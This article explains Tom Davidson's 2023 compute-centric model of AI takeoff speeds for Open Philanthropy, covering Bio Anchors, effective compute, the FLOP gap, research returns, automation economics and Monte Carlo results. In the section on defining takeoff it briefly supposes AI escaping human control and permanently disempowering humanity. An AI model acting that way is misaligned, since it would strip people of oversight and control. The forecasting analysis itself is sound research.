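# Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model and Open Philanthropy's judgment of how much time remained

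## What was the report, and what question did it ask?

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) is a report by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how many years would pass between AI that could do a fifth of the mental work people are now paid to do and AI that could do all of it. He estimated the answer with an economic simulation, which gave a median of about three years.

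Davidson released a draft on 23 January 2023 and announced it on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post titled *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In March he presented the draft at an event held by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, which posted the recording as *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Open Philanthropy published the final version on 27 June 2023. Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, wrote the code for the simulation and built a web page where anyone can rerun it with other numbers.

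### The funder and its research reports

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and Open Philanthropy worked mainly as the couple's outsourced staff for most of its history, as its communications director explains in *The story behind our new name*. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) attributed the change to its growing work for other donors and put its giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion, across causes including global health, farm animal welfare and housing policy.

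AI safety was only one of these causes, but Open Philanthropy was a large funder in a small field. The 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, said Open Philanthropy had $20 billion and probably most of the money in AI safety. Its beliefs about AI therefore mattered to many people besides its own staff, and it put unusual effort into forming them. Staff researchers spent months or years on single questions and published book-length reports. One estimated how much computation the human brain performs. Others examined whether AI could cause explosive economic growth and how likely advanced AI looks to someone who knows little about the technology.

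These reports did not necessarily represent Open Philanthropy's views. When Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher there, released her *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, she asked readers not to share its key graphs on social media, partly because the conclusions did not yet reflect the organisation's "institutional view". Davidson likewise presented his probabilities as his own. A published report is therefore better evidence of what one well-placed employee thought than of what the people who approved the grants thought.

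### Bio Anchors, the forecast that Davidson extended

Davidson's model starts from Cotra's draft, usually called Bio Anchors. Open Philanthropy had asked her to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her precise target was "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, described as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. His plain-language summary, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), is the easiest introduction to the method.

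Modern AI systems learn by trial and error in a process called training, which uses a great deal of computing power, or compute. Researchers measure it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020, and she looked to biology for comparisons, the "anchors" of the title. Her main anchors start from the size of the human brain. As Karnofsky explains, she assumed a model about ten times as big, to allow for the chance that artificial networks are less efficient than brains, and then asked how long each practice attempt at a task would take. A system can try to label a photograph in about a second, whereas a try at writing a scientific paper might take months, and training needs an enormous number of tries. If every try took days, weeks or months of thought, training in 2021 would have cost about a million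 trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Technical reviewers found the length of the tries the most contentious part of the analysis. Another anchor was far more conservative, with training needing about as much computation as all the animals in evolutionary history had performed. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90% of her confidence over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

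Cotra then turned that requirement into a date. Better algorithms lower the requirement each year, while the largest training run anyone can afford grows because chips get cheaper and companies spend more. She projected both trends forward to find the year when the largest affordable run would meet the requirement, making transformative AI possible. Because the starting requirement was so uncertain, she got a range of dates.

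Cotra recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that the median was about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. Karnofsky gives about a 50% chance by 2055, and Davidson uses a median of 2053 in his main comparison but 2050 in a table of central cases. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Cotra's conservative settings moved the median to 2090, and her aggressive ones moved it to 2040, according to the forum post *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

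The 2020 model gave AI no role in building AI. It assumed that algorithms and hardware would improve at steady exponential rates regardless of who did the research or how much money went into it, so a system that could do half of a chip designer's job would not have changed the calculation. In 2021, Karnofsky listed this omission among the reasons the forecast might be too cautious. Systems well short of the target could still earn a lot of money or help researchers make compute cheaper, and either would bring the decisive training run forward.

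By August 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040 and more than doubled her probability for 2036, to 35%. She had originally pictured a system able to do almost everything a remote worker does. The main reason she gave for the change was that she now thought automating most of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because AI progress would then speed up many times over and the other abilities would soon follow. She ranked the influence of investment and early AI systems on the pace of research lower, and thanked Davidson, who was already working on the problem, for developing that idea. Even 2040 may have been too late an estimate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, defends much of the method but finds a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed.

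Davidson kept her framework and made two large changes, which he describes in his January post. In his version, progress in algorithms and chips depends on how much the world spends on research, and that spending rises as AI gets closer to human level. AI systems also take over part of the research before they can do all of it. Together with some smaller changes, such as larger training budgets, these moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043, although Davidson used the same estimates of the compute such a system would need.

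### When it arrives, and how long the last stretch takes

If partly capable AI systems matter, a forecast needs more than one date. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, and they are separate from takeoff speed.

Two worlds could both get human-level AI in 2045 but have very different amounts of time to prepare for it. Governments, firms and workers would have fifteen years to learn from increasingly capable systems if AI able to take over a fifth of mental work appeared in 2030, but only one year if it appeared in 2044. Even if human-level AI didn't arrive until 2080, it could still come only a year after systems that do a fifth of the work.

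Bio Anchors was an attempt to estimate the arrival date. Davidson's model produces one too, but he designed it to measure the interval.

### How Davidson defined the interval

Davidson measures takeoff speed as the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate 100%, so a shorter period means a faster takeoff. He admits that he knows no very principled way to choose these endpoints.

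A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This covers nearly all office work and the mental part of manual work, such as a plumber interpreting what is under the sink. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, so 20% means a fifth of the total value, not a fifth of the number of tasks.

AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows, and could finish within one year if they made it a priority. They need not have done this work already.

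AI can perform a task if it does the task as well as a human professional, and can automate it if it is also possible to run enough copies to replace everyone who now does it. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks this well, whether as one system or as many narrow ones working together. If computing power were so scarce that the world could run only a thousand copies, AGI would exist but the takeoff would not yet be over. This rarely matters in his simulations, because by the time a developer can afford to train such a system, there is usually plenty of compute to run it.

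Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% too low, since a single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for it, and 50% too high, since AI might already be transforming the world by then. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and workers earn about half of it, so automating 20% of their labour would be worth around $10 trillion a year if firms used the AI wherever it was profitable. Davidson notes that this figure is a little high in one respect, because many tasks also have a physical component. He cites estimates that the AI market at the time was between $10 billion and $100 billion, and infers that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

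At 100%, AI systems could together replace all human cognitive output. Davidson chose this endpoint partly because he believes that by then AI very likely could permanently disempower humanity if it were inclined to.

Davidson names several weaknesses in this measure. The share of tasks AI could do is hard to measure in practice, and a list of tasks fixed in 2020 slowly goes out of date as the economy creates new ones. The definition's most consequential feature is that it tracks what AI is capable of, which the world may be slow to use. In the January post, Davidson guessed that capability would take about three years to go from 20% to 100%, but that actual use would take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided the AI stays under human control. Old habits, worried workers and cautious regulators would all slow adoption. If AI escaped human control,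 he expected the order to reverse, with its impact arriving suddenly once the systems could override human decisions about where to use them.

### Two other meanings of takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "takeoff" for the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond any human, which begins roughly where Davidson's takeoff ends. Davidson discussed Bostrom's period and guessed that it would last less than a year, but he thought the more important disagreement was about the earlier period, between AI that is below human level yet hugely influential and AI that matches people. A forecast of a "three-year takeoff" in Davidson's sense therefore does not cover the period that Bostrom's readers would expect.

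Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth in a 2018 essay. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. An advantage of this test is that statisticians already measure output. Davidson considered a similar measure, the time it takes for growth to rise from 5% to 30% a year, but decided against using it as his main one because AI might improve explosively while bottlenecks limited its effect on the economy. For example, if AI went from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in two years, but firms took fifteen years to adopt it, takeoff would be fast by Davidson's measure and might be slow by one based on growth.

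### Continuous progress can still be fast

Davidson and Christiano disagree about more than measurement. In the older debate, people who expected a fast takeoff often also expected a jump, some discovery that would take AI from mediocre to superhuman almost at once. People who doubted the jump could therefore think it reasonable to expect a gradual transition. Davidson agrees with Christiano that progress will probably be continuous. He gives only about a 6% chance to a substantial discontinuity around the human range, meaning more than ten years' worth of earlier progress arriving on a single occasion. But his central claim is that continuous progress can be fast enough to have much the same effect as a jump. In the January post, he wrote that even without a jump there was about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, and about a 60% chance that it would last less than five.

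The steepness has two sources, neither of which requires a breakthrough. First, AI that can do everything may not be much harder to build than AI that can do a fifth of everything. Second, progress may be unusually quick by the time the less capable system exists, because the prospect of $10 trillion a year gives investors a strong reason to fund bigger training runs and more research, and the AI itself is doing some of that research.

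Davidson also argues against people who expect the transition to take decades. They would have to believe that AI below human level will be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, that AGI does not require an extremely large amount of compute, and that AGI will still arrive decades after AI becomes that valuable. He finds this combination hard to defend, because AI that valuable would attract enough money and do enough research to make training runs grow rapidly, and they would reach a requirement that is not extremely large within about ten years. He thinks a very slow takeoff is still possible, but mainly if AGI is very hard to build.

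## How does the model turn computing power into years?

Davidson calculates the number of years by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more computing power it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work, and the speed is how fast the largest training run in the world grows. Most of his effort goes into the speed, which changes over that period.

### Effective compute

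A larger training run usually produces a more capable system, and so does a better algorithm. Davidson measures both on one scale, effective compute, by asking how many FLOP the same result would have taken with the algorithms of 2020. If the algorithms of 2025 get ten times as much out of each FLOP, a run in 2025 counts as ten times its physical size. For the largest run,

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

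where "software" is that efficiency multiplier and "FLOP per dollar" is how much computation a dollar of chips buys.

Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add. This holds exactly for continuous growth rates, which Davidson uses throughout. A quantity with a continuous rate of g grows by a factor of e^g in a year. In an example from *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text behind his summary, spending grows at 30% and the other two terms at 40% each, so effective compute grows at 110% and triples every year. To compare such rates with a distance, he converts them into orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Dividing a continuous rate by 2.3 gives OOMs per year, so 110% is a little under half an OOM a year.

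Davidson's median guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 1e36 FLOP, a 1 followed by 36 zeros. That is ten times the median he takes from Cotra for transformative AI, because he thinks AGI is harder to build. His best guess for AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks is 1e32 FLOP. The AGI requirement is 10,000 times larger, or 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and he calls this difference the effective FLOP gap. These estimates assume that ability depends on effective compute, which critics dispute.

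### Eight years without help from AI

Davidson first works out how long the crossing would take if firms kept training better AI but used it only for demonstrations. In that case, AI does nothing to speed up research or the economy, so the growth comes entirely from human investment.

In Davidson's example, the gap is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). One comes from giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. The other three come from better algorithms, better chips and a larger supply of chips, which together add about 0.4 OOMs a year. Three divided by 0.4 is 7.5, which Davidson rounds to 8 years. Reallocating the chips adds no time because it happens during the same years.

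If the gap is only 2 OOMs, the same reasoning gives two to three years. Halving the gap cuts the time by more than half because transferring chips still covers one OOM, and a developer can transfer chips much faster than the industry can improve them or make more.

In his slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson does the same division of gap by speed, but includes AI's contribution. In his median case, a gap of about 3.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) at 1.3 OOMs a year takes about three years. His conservative case, 8 OOMs at 0.5 a year, takes 16 years, and his aggressive case, 1 OOM at 2 a year, takes six months.

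### Why four orders of magnitude?

Nobody can measure the gap directly, because nobody has built the AI at either end of it. Davidson chose 4 OOMs after comparing several kinds of indirect evidence, and he considers anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

The training requirement for AGI sets an upper limit. The largest run he knew of had used about 3e24 FLOP, and 1e36 is 11.5 OOMs above that. In his summary he nevertheless puts the limit at under 7.5 OOMs, which does not follow from his own figures. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he gives it as 12. He then tightens the limit by judging that a run 300 times larger, about 1e27 FLOP, would still not produce AI able to do a fifth of cognitive work. From 1e27 to 1e36 is 9 OOMs, and this is the bound to use. (A limit of 7.5 would fit a starting point of 3e28 FLOP, which he reaches in the full text by extrapolating AI revenues, but he does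 not make that argument in the summary.)

To gauge how much extra compute improves AI, Davidson compared two of OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 took about 100 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he allowed another factor of 3 for better algorithms, for a total of roughly 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The improvement was noticeable to anyone who had used both. He guessed that once AI could do 20% of language-based tasks, it would need about two more jumps of that size, or 5 OOMs, to do all of them. He lowered this to about 4 to account for more efficient ways of training, then raised it back to 5 because cognitive work is more varied than language work.

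Benchmark scores led to a similar estimate. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the performance of GPT models on a set of benchmarks, and his projections had them passing 90% on the first benchmark about 4 to 5 OOMs before the last. Davidson reduced this gap to about 3 OOMs for technical reasons, then added 2 because paid tasks vary far more than language tests do. He acknowledges that this addition, nearly half the total, is a guess.

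Horizon length, the duration of each practice attempt in Bio Anchors, could widen the gap further. For example, ten-second attempts might be enough to train AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work, while AGI needs month-long attempts. A month is about 5 OOMs longer than ten seconds, so AGI would then take at least 5 OOMs more compute. Davidson gives this possibility little weight, partly because he thinks the concept's usefulness is debatable, but he takes it more seriously in scenarios where training AGI takes a very large amount of compute.

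Evidence from brains suggests a much smaller gap. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson infers that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 such increases, which would add around 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He thinks that would intuitively cover the whole range from doing less than a fifth of tasks to doing nearly all of them. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much training compute, because it also needs more data, so the gap would be 2 orders of magnitude. If training compute grew only tenfold, as the computation a person's brain does while learning would, the gap would be 1 order of magnitude. Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic. It also assumes that AI abilities rise together as a person's do, but he points out that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers and nobody with an IQ of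 45 can do that in their head.

Another reason to expect a small gap is that AI can be hard to fit into office routines. An AI system might write a good presentation from a plan, but putting the plan into a format it can use could be more trouble than writing the slides. Davidson imagines 100 basic tasks, with each job using 90 of them, and supposes that firms can bring AI into a job only once it can do 80 of those 90. AI would then improve for years while changing very little, before moving into almost every job at about the same time. His definition of "readily" strengthens this effect, because it allows firms only a year to reorganise.

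In the *Takeoff speeds report* he gives each of these considerations a weight from 1 to 5, and the weighted average partly led him to 4 OOMs. The language-model comparisons and the brain-size evidence in humans get roughly equal weight but support different answers, so the figure is a compromise. His estimate also depends on the training requirement. If AGI needed only 1e30 FLOP, he would guess a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs, and if it needed 1e38 or more, 5 to 6. At the speeds of the simple example above, a gap of 1 OOM would take about a year and a half to cross, and a gap of 8 OOMs more than 17 years.

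### How quickly spending on the largest run can grow

Davidson describes the growth rates in the *Takeoff speeds report* as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". These rates apply after what he calls wake-up, the point at which investors and governments grasp what AI could be worth.

Davidson splits spending on the largest run into the world's total spending on AI computation and the share of it that goes to that run. After wake-up, he expects buyers to want more chips than factories can make, so growth in the total depends on how fast the industry can expand. The revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had grown at between 14% and 29% a year. Countries in the Second World War had mostly increased their munitions output by 20% to 45% a year, though munitions are simpler to make than chips. A new chip factory takes two to five years to build. Davidson took a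 rough average and got 22% a year, which doubles the total about every three years.

The share of the world's computing power that goes to a single training run can rise faster, but only up to a point. Davidson thinks one run could realistically use about a tenth of the computation the world can do in a year, for instance by using 30% of all chips for four months. In 2022 that left room for the share to grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude. He expected the room to shrink to 1 or 2 orders of magnitude by 2030, because training budgets were growing much faster than the supply of chips.

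If training runs still have room to grow at the start of takeoff, they could grow suddenly. A company or government could agree with NVIDIA or TSMC to buy most of a year's output and make the largest run 100 times bigger. If the gap were 2 OOMs or less, that purchase alone would close it. Davidson notes the odd implication that spending more on training earlier, while AI is still weak, would remove this danger, but he does not recommend it because it might also bring wake-up and AGI forward.

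Davidson makes a slip in his growth rate for the share. In the summary, he writes that it grows "by ~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but a continuous rate of 72% multiplies a quantity by e^0.72, or about 2.05, each year. Tripling takes a rate of 110%. In the full text he guesses that the share will rise by one OOM every two years, which is about 110%, but he uses about 75% when he adds up the components. The total speed he reports for this early phase, about 0.7 OOMs a year, fits the slower rate. Tripling would have made it about 0.8.

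The slip doesn't affect the eight-year answer, because the share grows by its one order of magnitude in about two years at the faster rate and about three at the slower, and the other three orders of magnitude take much longer either way. For a gap of two orders of magnitude, the slip changes the result by a few months at most.

### What research spending buys

The remaining growth comes from better chips and better algorithms. Davidson ties both to research spending with a semi-endogenous growth model, which economists use to describe technical progress when new ideas get harder to find. Its main rule is that each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles the technology r times. If R is everything anyone has spent on chip research so far, then

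FLOP per dollar is proportional to R^r

and the growth rate of FLOP per dollar is r times the growth rate of R.

Davidson estimated r by dividing the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative spending on semiconductor research. Between 2006 and 2022, the FLOP per dollar of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, grew at 28% a year, while cumulative research spending grew at 5.4%, so r is about 5.2. Each doubling of cumulative spending therefore yields roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar, a 32-fold improvement. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts r at about 7 for 1970 to 2008 and, using a broader measure of chips, at a little over 4 for the following decade. In the simulation, r falls towards zero as chips approach their physical limits.

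Davidson had much weaker data for software. Tamay Besiroglu had counted how many people were publishing machine-learning papers, and after some adjustments Davidson took research inputs in computer vision to be growing at 20% a year. OpenAI had found that the compute needed to match an older image-recognition system halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew at a rate of 52%. These figures give an r of about 2.5. Davidson halved it to 1.25, following Cotra, who had argued that researchers get quick feedback on a standard image test and would make slower progress on something nobody had done before. His simulations allow for values of r from 0.8 to 5.

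A lower r means progress gets harder more quickly. With an r of 5.2, each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 14% more research than the last, while each doubling of software, with an r of 1.25, takes about 74% more.

Chip progress in the model depends on cumulative research spending, so it responds slowly when annual spending starts growing faster. Davidson expects annual spending on chip research to grow at 17% after wake-up, up from about 5% before. If the cumulative total also grew at 17%, FLOP per dollar would double roughly every nine months. But the total includes decades of earlier spending, so its growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%. In the model, chips therefore improve at about their old pace at first, doubling in FLOP per dollar every three years, and then speed up. Davidson suspected that this was too slow, since a one-off jump in research budgets would shorten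 the delay.

The 0.4 OOMs a year in the simple example comes from these estimates. The supply of chips grows at 22% a year. Software grows at 31%, because cumulative software spending grows at 25% and each doubling of it yields 1.25 doublings of software. Growth in FLOP per dollar starts at about 23% and, on Davidson's assumptions, averages a little under 40% over the first seven or eight years. The three growth rates add up to about 92% a year, or 0.4 OOMs.

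That is well below the past rate. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* cites Epoch's finding that the effective compute of the largest run had grown by about one order of magnitude (OOM) a year over the previous decade. Half of this came from higher spending, which cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. But algorithms contributed 0.4 OOMs a year, while a software growth rate of 31% adds only 0.13. The slow software rate is a deliberately cautious choice that lengthens the estimate.

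### What changes when AI does part of the work

Davidson takes his account of automation from growth economics, where economists often treat the economy as a large collection of tasks. If AI takes over half of them, people can concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour and its output doubles. If AI only matches that doubling on its own tasks, total output doubles. When AI takes over a share x of the tasks, this effect multiplies output by 1/(1 − x).

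Output can rise further, because developers can run many more copies of an AI system than there were workers. How much further depends on whether plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. A bank with unlimited AI accountants may still have to wait for a human to approve each loan. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If output before automation is 1, it becomes

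Y = [x·a^ρ + (1 − x)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is AI's output on each task it has taken over and h is the human output on each remaining task, which equals 1/(1 − x). The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one kind of work can replace another.

When ρ is negative, a^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of AI workers grows, leaving only the human term. Output then approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the ceiling 1/(1 − x)^3.

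| Share of tasks AI has automated | Smallest rise in output | Largest rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

When AI automates 50% of tasks, the factor of 8 comes from a doubling as people move to the remaining tasks and a further factor of 4 from unlimited AI labour. Automating the later tasks raises the ceiling most. Going from 20% to 50% of tasks raises it about fourfold, and going from 50% to 75% raises it eightfold.

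The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. As ρ approaches zero, the power grows without limit and the ceiling disappears. With a strongly negative ρ, the power approaches 1, so extra AI workers help only by freeing people for other tasks. Davidson describes the evidence for his value of ρ as only weakly relevant, and one of his critics' main disagreements with him is over whether research behaves this way at all.

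The same calculation applies to research if Y is the amount of research done in a year. AI's effect multiplies with that of human investment, so if growing budgets double the effort going into chip design and AI doubles it again, the total rises fourfold. If AI suddenly became able to do 20% of software research, software's growth rate would jump from 31% a year to somewhere between 39% and 61%. The gain would then fade as the extra research used up the easier ideas, unless AI kept taking over more tasks.

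Davidson uses a simpler version of the equation in the *Takeoff speeds report*, without the ceiling, to estimate when AI starts to matter more than rising human investment. In chip and software research, this happens once AI does about 25% of the cognitive tasks. In expanding the supply of chips, it happens at about 45%. He guesses that including the ceiling would put the research figure closer to 35%. Early automation therefore helps less than wake-up does, and most of AI's contribution comes late in the crossing.

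Davidson also assumes that research on AI and chips is somewhat easier to automate than the average job. By the time AI can take over 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already have taken over 40% of research tasks. In his simulations, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

### Wake-up

Davidson assumes that investment speeds up once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He estimates that the labour for those tasks is worth about $3 trillion a year, though AI need not be earning that much for investment to speed up.

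Crossing this threshold changes the growth rates at once. The labour and equipment going into chip research grow at about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the human labour in software research grows at 25% instead of 20%. The largest training run takes a rapidly growing share of the world's chips, and developers also set aside more compute to run AI researchers. Since 6% comes well before 20%, these changes have normally begun by the time takeoff starts, so investment is already high at the start of the period Davidson measures.

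The model doesn't calculate investment from what firms would find profitable, which Davidson called a significant weakness of the report on the Effective Altruism Forum. He assumes that investment will rise faster once enough important actors recognize AI's potential, whereas in some economic models investors choose how much to spend based on expected profits. The 6% threshold stands in for those decisions, so a firm in his simulation can't decide that the next training run isn't worth the money, or spend everything early to get ahead of a rival.

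### What more AI labour cannot supply

Some work needs machines, buildings or materials, and no number of AI systems can do it by thinking alone. Davidson therefore assigns a fixed share of tasks to physical capital, and neither people nor AI can take them over. Even with unlimited AGIs, the amount of equipment eventually limits output, which can then rise only if the world builds more equipment or invents something better.

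Davidson guesses that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would multiply world output by about 6 and the pace of chip research by about 100. He calls these wild guesses. The numbers differ so much because he thinks the general economy needs much more equipment than chip research does. In the simpler equations of the *Takeoff speeds report*, capital accounts for half of the production of goods and services but 30% of chip research.

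Software research needs little equipment apart from computers, so compute for experiments takes the place of capital. A researcher with an idea for a better algorithm usually has to train a model to test it. Experiments are limited by physical FLOP, which a better algorithm doesn't increase even though it raises effective compute. Software progress can therefore slow for lack of experiments even when there are plenty of AI researchers to plan them, though how much it would slow is disputed.

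### One step of the simulation

These parts all affect one another, and Davidson knew of no simple formula for calculating the length of takeoff from them. He therefore uses a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, which advances in small time steps. Epoch's mathematical account, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, places three CES production functions at the model's centre, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each uses capital, labour, effective compute, the current level of automation and a general measure of productivity.

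At each step, the simulation multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective FLOP of the largest training run. It then looks up the share of tasks AI can perform at that level. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, a step that begins with the largest run at 1e32 effective FLOP gives a share of 20%. The share reaches 100% at 1e36, and the other shares are spread around these two points.

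The model then checks whether there is enough compute to run the AI in place of the people who do those tasks, and there usually is. A training run of 1e36 FLOP spread over four months would use about 1e29 FLOP per second. Davidson assumes that one AGI needs 1e16 FLOP per second, so the same hardware could run about 10 trillion of them.

With that abundance, developers can often make up for a smaller training run by giving the trained system longer to think, and Davidson's model can include this tradeoff. OpenAI found that generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the system 30 times larger. Davidson thinks this tradeoff could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more.

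Next, the simulation divides the world's capital, workers and compute among producing goods, improving chips and improving software. The production functions turn these inputs into annual rates of economic output, chip research and software research. The research adds to the cumulative totals, and the values of r determine how much FLOP per dollar and software improve. Economic growth increases capital and spending on training. If automation lifts growth in world output from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run grows 4 percentage points faster. Labour and general productivity follow paths set in advance.

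Better software takes effect immediately on every chip in the world, but a new chip design has no effect until factories make the chips. The model therefore tracks chips already in use separately from those made each year. In the model, AI speeds up invention only in software and hardware. It helps to produce everything else but doesn't invent new medicines or materials. Davidson thinks this omission slightly slows takeoff in the model.

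The next step starts with better software, more compute per dollar and a larger budget. The largest training run grows, AI takes over a few more tasks, and there is more compute to run copies of it on the tasks it had already taken over. The newly automated tasks and the extra copies both increase the research done in the following step, so the curves bend upwards as the simulation approaches AGI.

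Readers can watch this happen in graphs on the playground, a web page introduced in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Someone who thinks Davidson was wrong to halve the returns to software research can enter 2.5 instead of 1.25. Davidson estimates in the *Takeoff speeds report* that this change makes AGI arrive about three years sooner. Epoch AI also has its own economic model of AI automation, GATE, and tells its users to trust the broad patterns more than the numbers.

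## What did the model predict, and which inputs drive the answer?

Davidson first estimated that human investment alone would need eight years, then revised that estimate each time he added a factor to the calculation, ending at three years.

### From eight years to three

The crossing takes eight years by simple division and about 12 years in Davidson's full simulation, which includes bottlenecks and complications that the division ignores. Both calculations assume that AI plays no part in research or the economy.

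Letting AI do some of the work cut the 12 years to about 5. Davidson explains this roughly 2.5-fold speedup with a simple example in a footnote to the version on Open Philanthropy's website. If the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still have to do, it doubles when half the tasks are left and quadruples when a quarter are left. Takeoff starts with 80% of tasks left and ends with none. The average over that range is 40%, so takeoff lasts 40% as long as it would without AI. This illustration adds no evidence, but it shows why most of the time saved comes near the end.

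In the model, takeoff lasts five years when every input is set to its best-guess value. Davidson was unsure of nearly all the inputs, so he also ran a Monte Carlo analysis, repeating the simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random. The median takeoff in those runs was about three years. One year of the difference comes from a smaller gap, with a median of 3.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) across the random draws. The other year comes from draws in which AI research is much easier to automate than the average job, so AI is already speeding up its own development when takeoff begins.

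### How the random draws work

For most inputs, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, where "aggressive" means tending towards a faster takeoff. Half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so if an input had a best guess of 4 and an aggressive value of 16, a draw between 4 and 8 would be as likely as one between 8 and 16.

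The training requirement for AGI is the exception. Davidson took Cotra's distribution from Bio Anchors and raised it by one order of magnitude. He also lowered the chance that training would take more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

The draws are correlated. If spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on chip research usually does too. A higher training requirement tends to come with a wider gap and slower growth in investment. Davidson suspected that he had made these correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme results. But no input can fall outside its conservative-to-aggressive range, which has the opposite effect.

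Some combinations of inputs contradict what was known in 2023. If AGI took 1e29 FLOP and the gap were 6 orders of magnitude, AI able to do a fifth of all cognitive work would take only 1e23 FLOP, and developers had already done larger training runs. Davidson therefore threw out any draw implying that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research. He then redrew the other inputs but kept the training requirement, because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for the fact that transformative AI did not seem close, and redrawing it would have counted the same evidence twice.

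This rule shrinks the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. It allows a low training requirement only when the gap is small, but it allows a high one with almost any gap.

### The main results

Davidson ran the full analysis twice because some people thought his median training requirement of about 1e36 FLOP was too high. The second run used a distribution with a median of about 1e31 FLOP, 100,000 times lower.

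| Percentile | Takeoff, median requirement 1e36 | Year AI could readily automate 100% | Takeoff, median requirement 1e31 | Year AI could readily automate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 2029.6 | 0.5 years | 2027.0 |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 2032.7 | 0.7 years | 2028.6 |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 2043.3 | 1.7 years | 2033.7 |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 2070.3 | 3.9 years | 2044.1 |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 2100 or later | 6.1 years | 2054.9 |

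The takeoff columns cover only the runs that reach full automation before 2100. *Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page on the model's website, reports that 89% of runs in the main analysis do so. Davidson's summary gives the 90th percentile as about 11 years in one place, but his table and the website both give 12.5.

The results in each column are ranked separately, so a row does not describe a single possible future. For the same reason, subtracting one median date from another does not give the median takeoff length. On the website, the median date for AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks is 2038.3, five years before the median for 100%, but the median takeoff is only 2.9 years. A minority of very long takeoffs raises the average takeoff to 5.1 years.

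Takeoffs of less than a year happen mainly when the gap is small and the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so one large purchase of chips can close most of the gap. Some short takeoffs also occur in simulations where AI has taken over much of AI research before the measured takeoff period begins.

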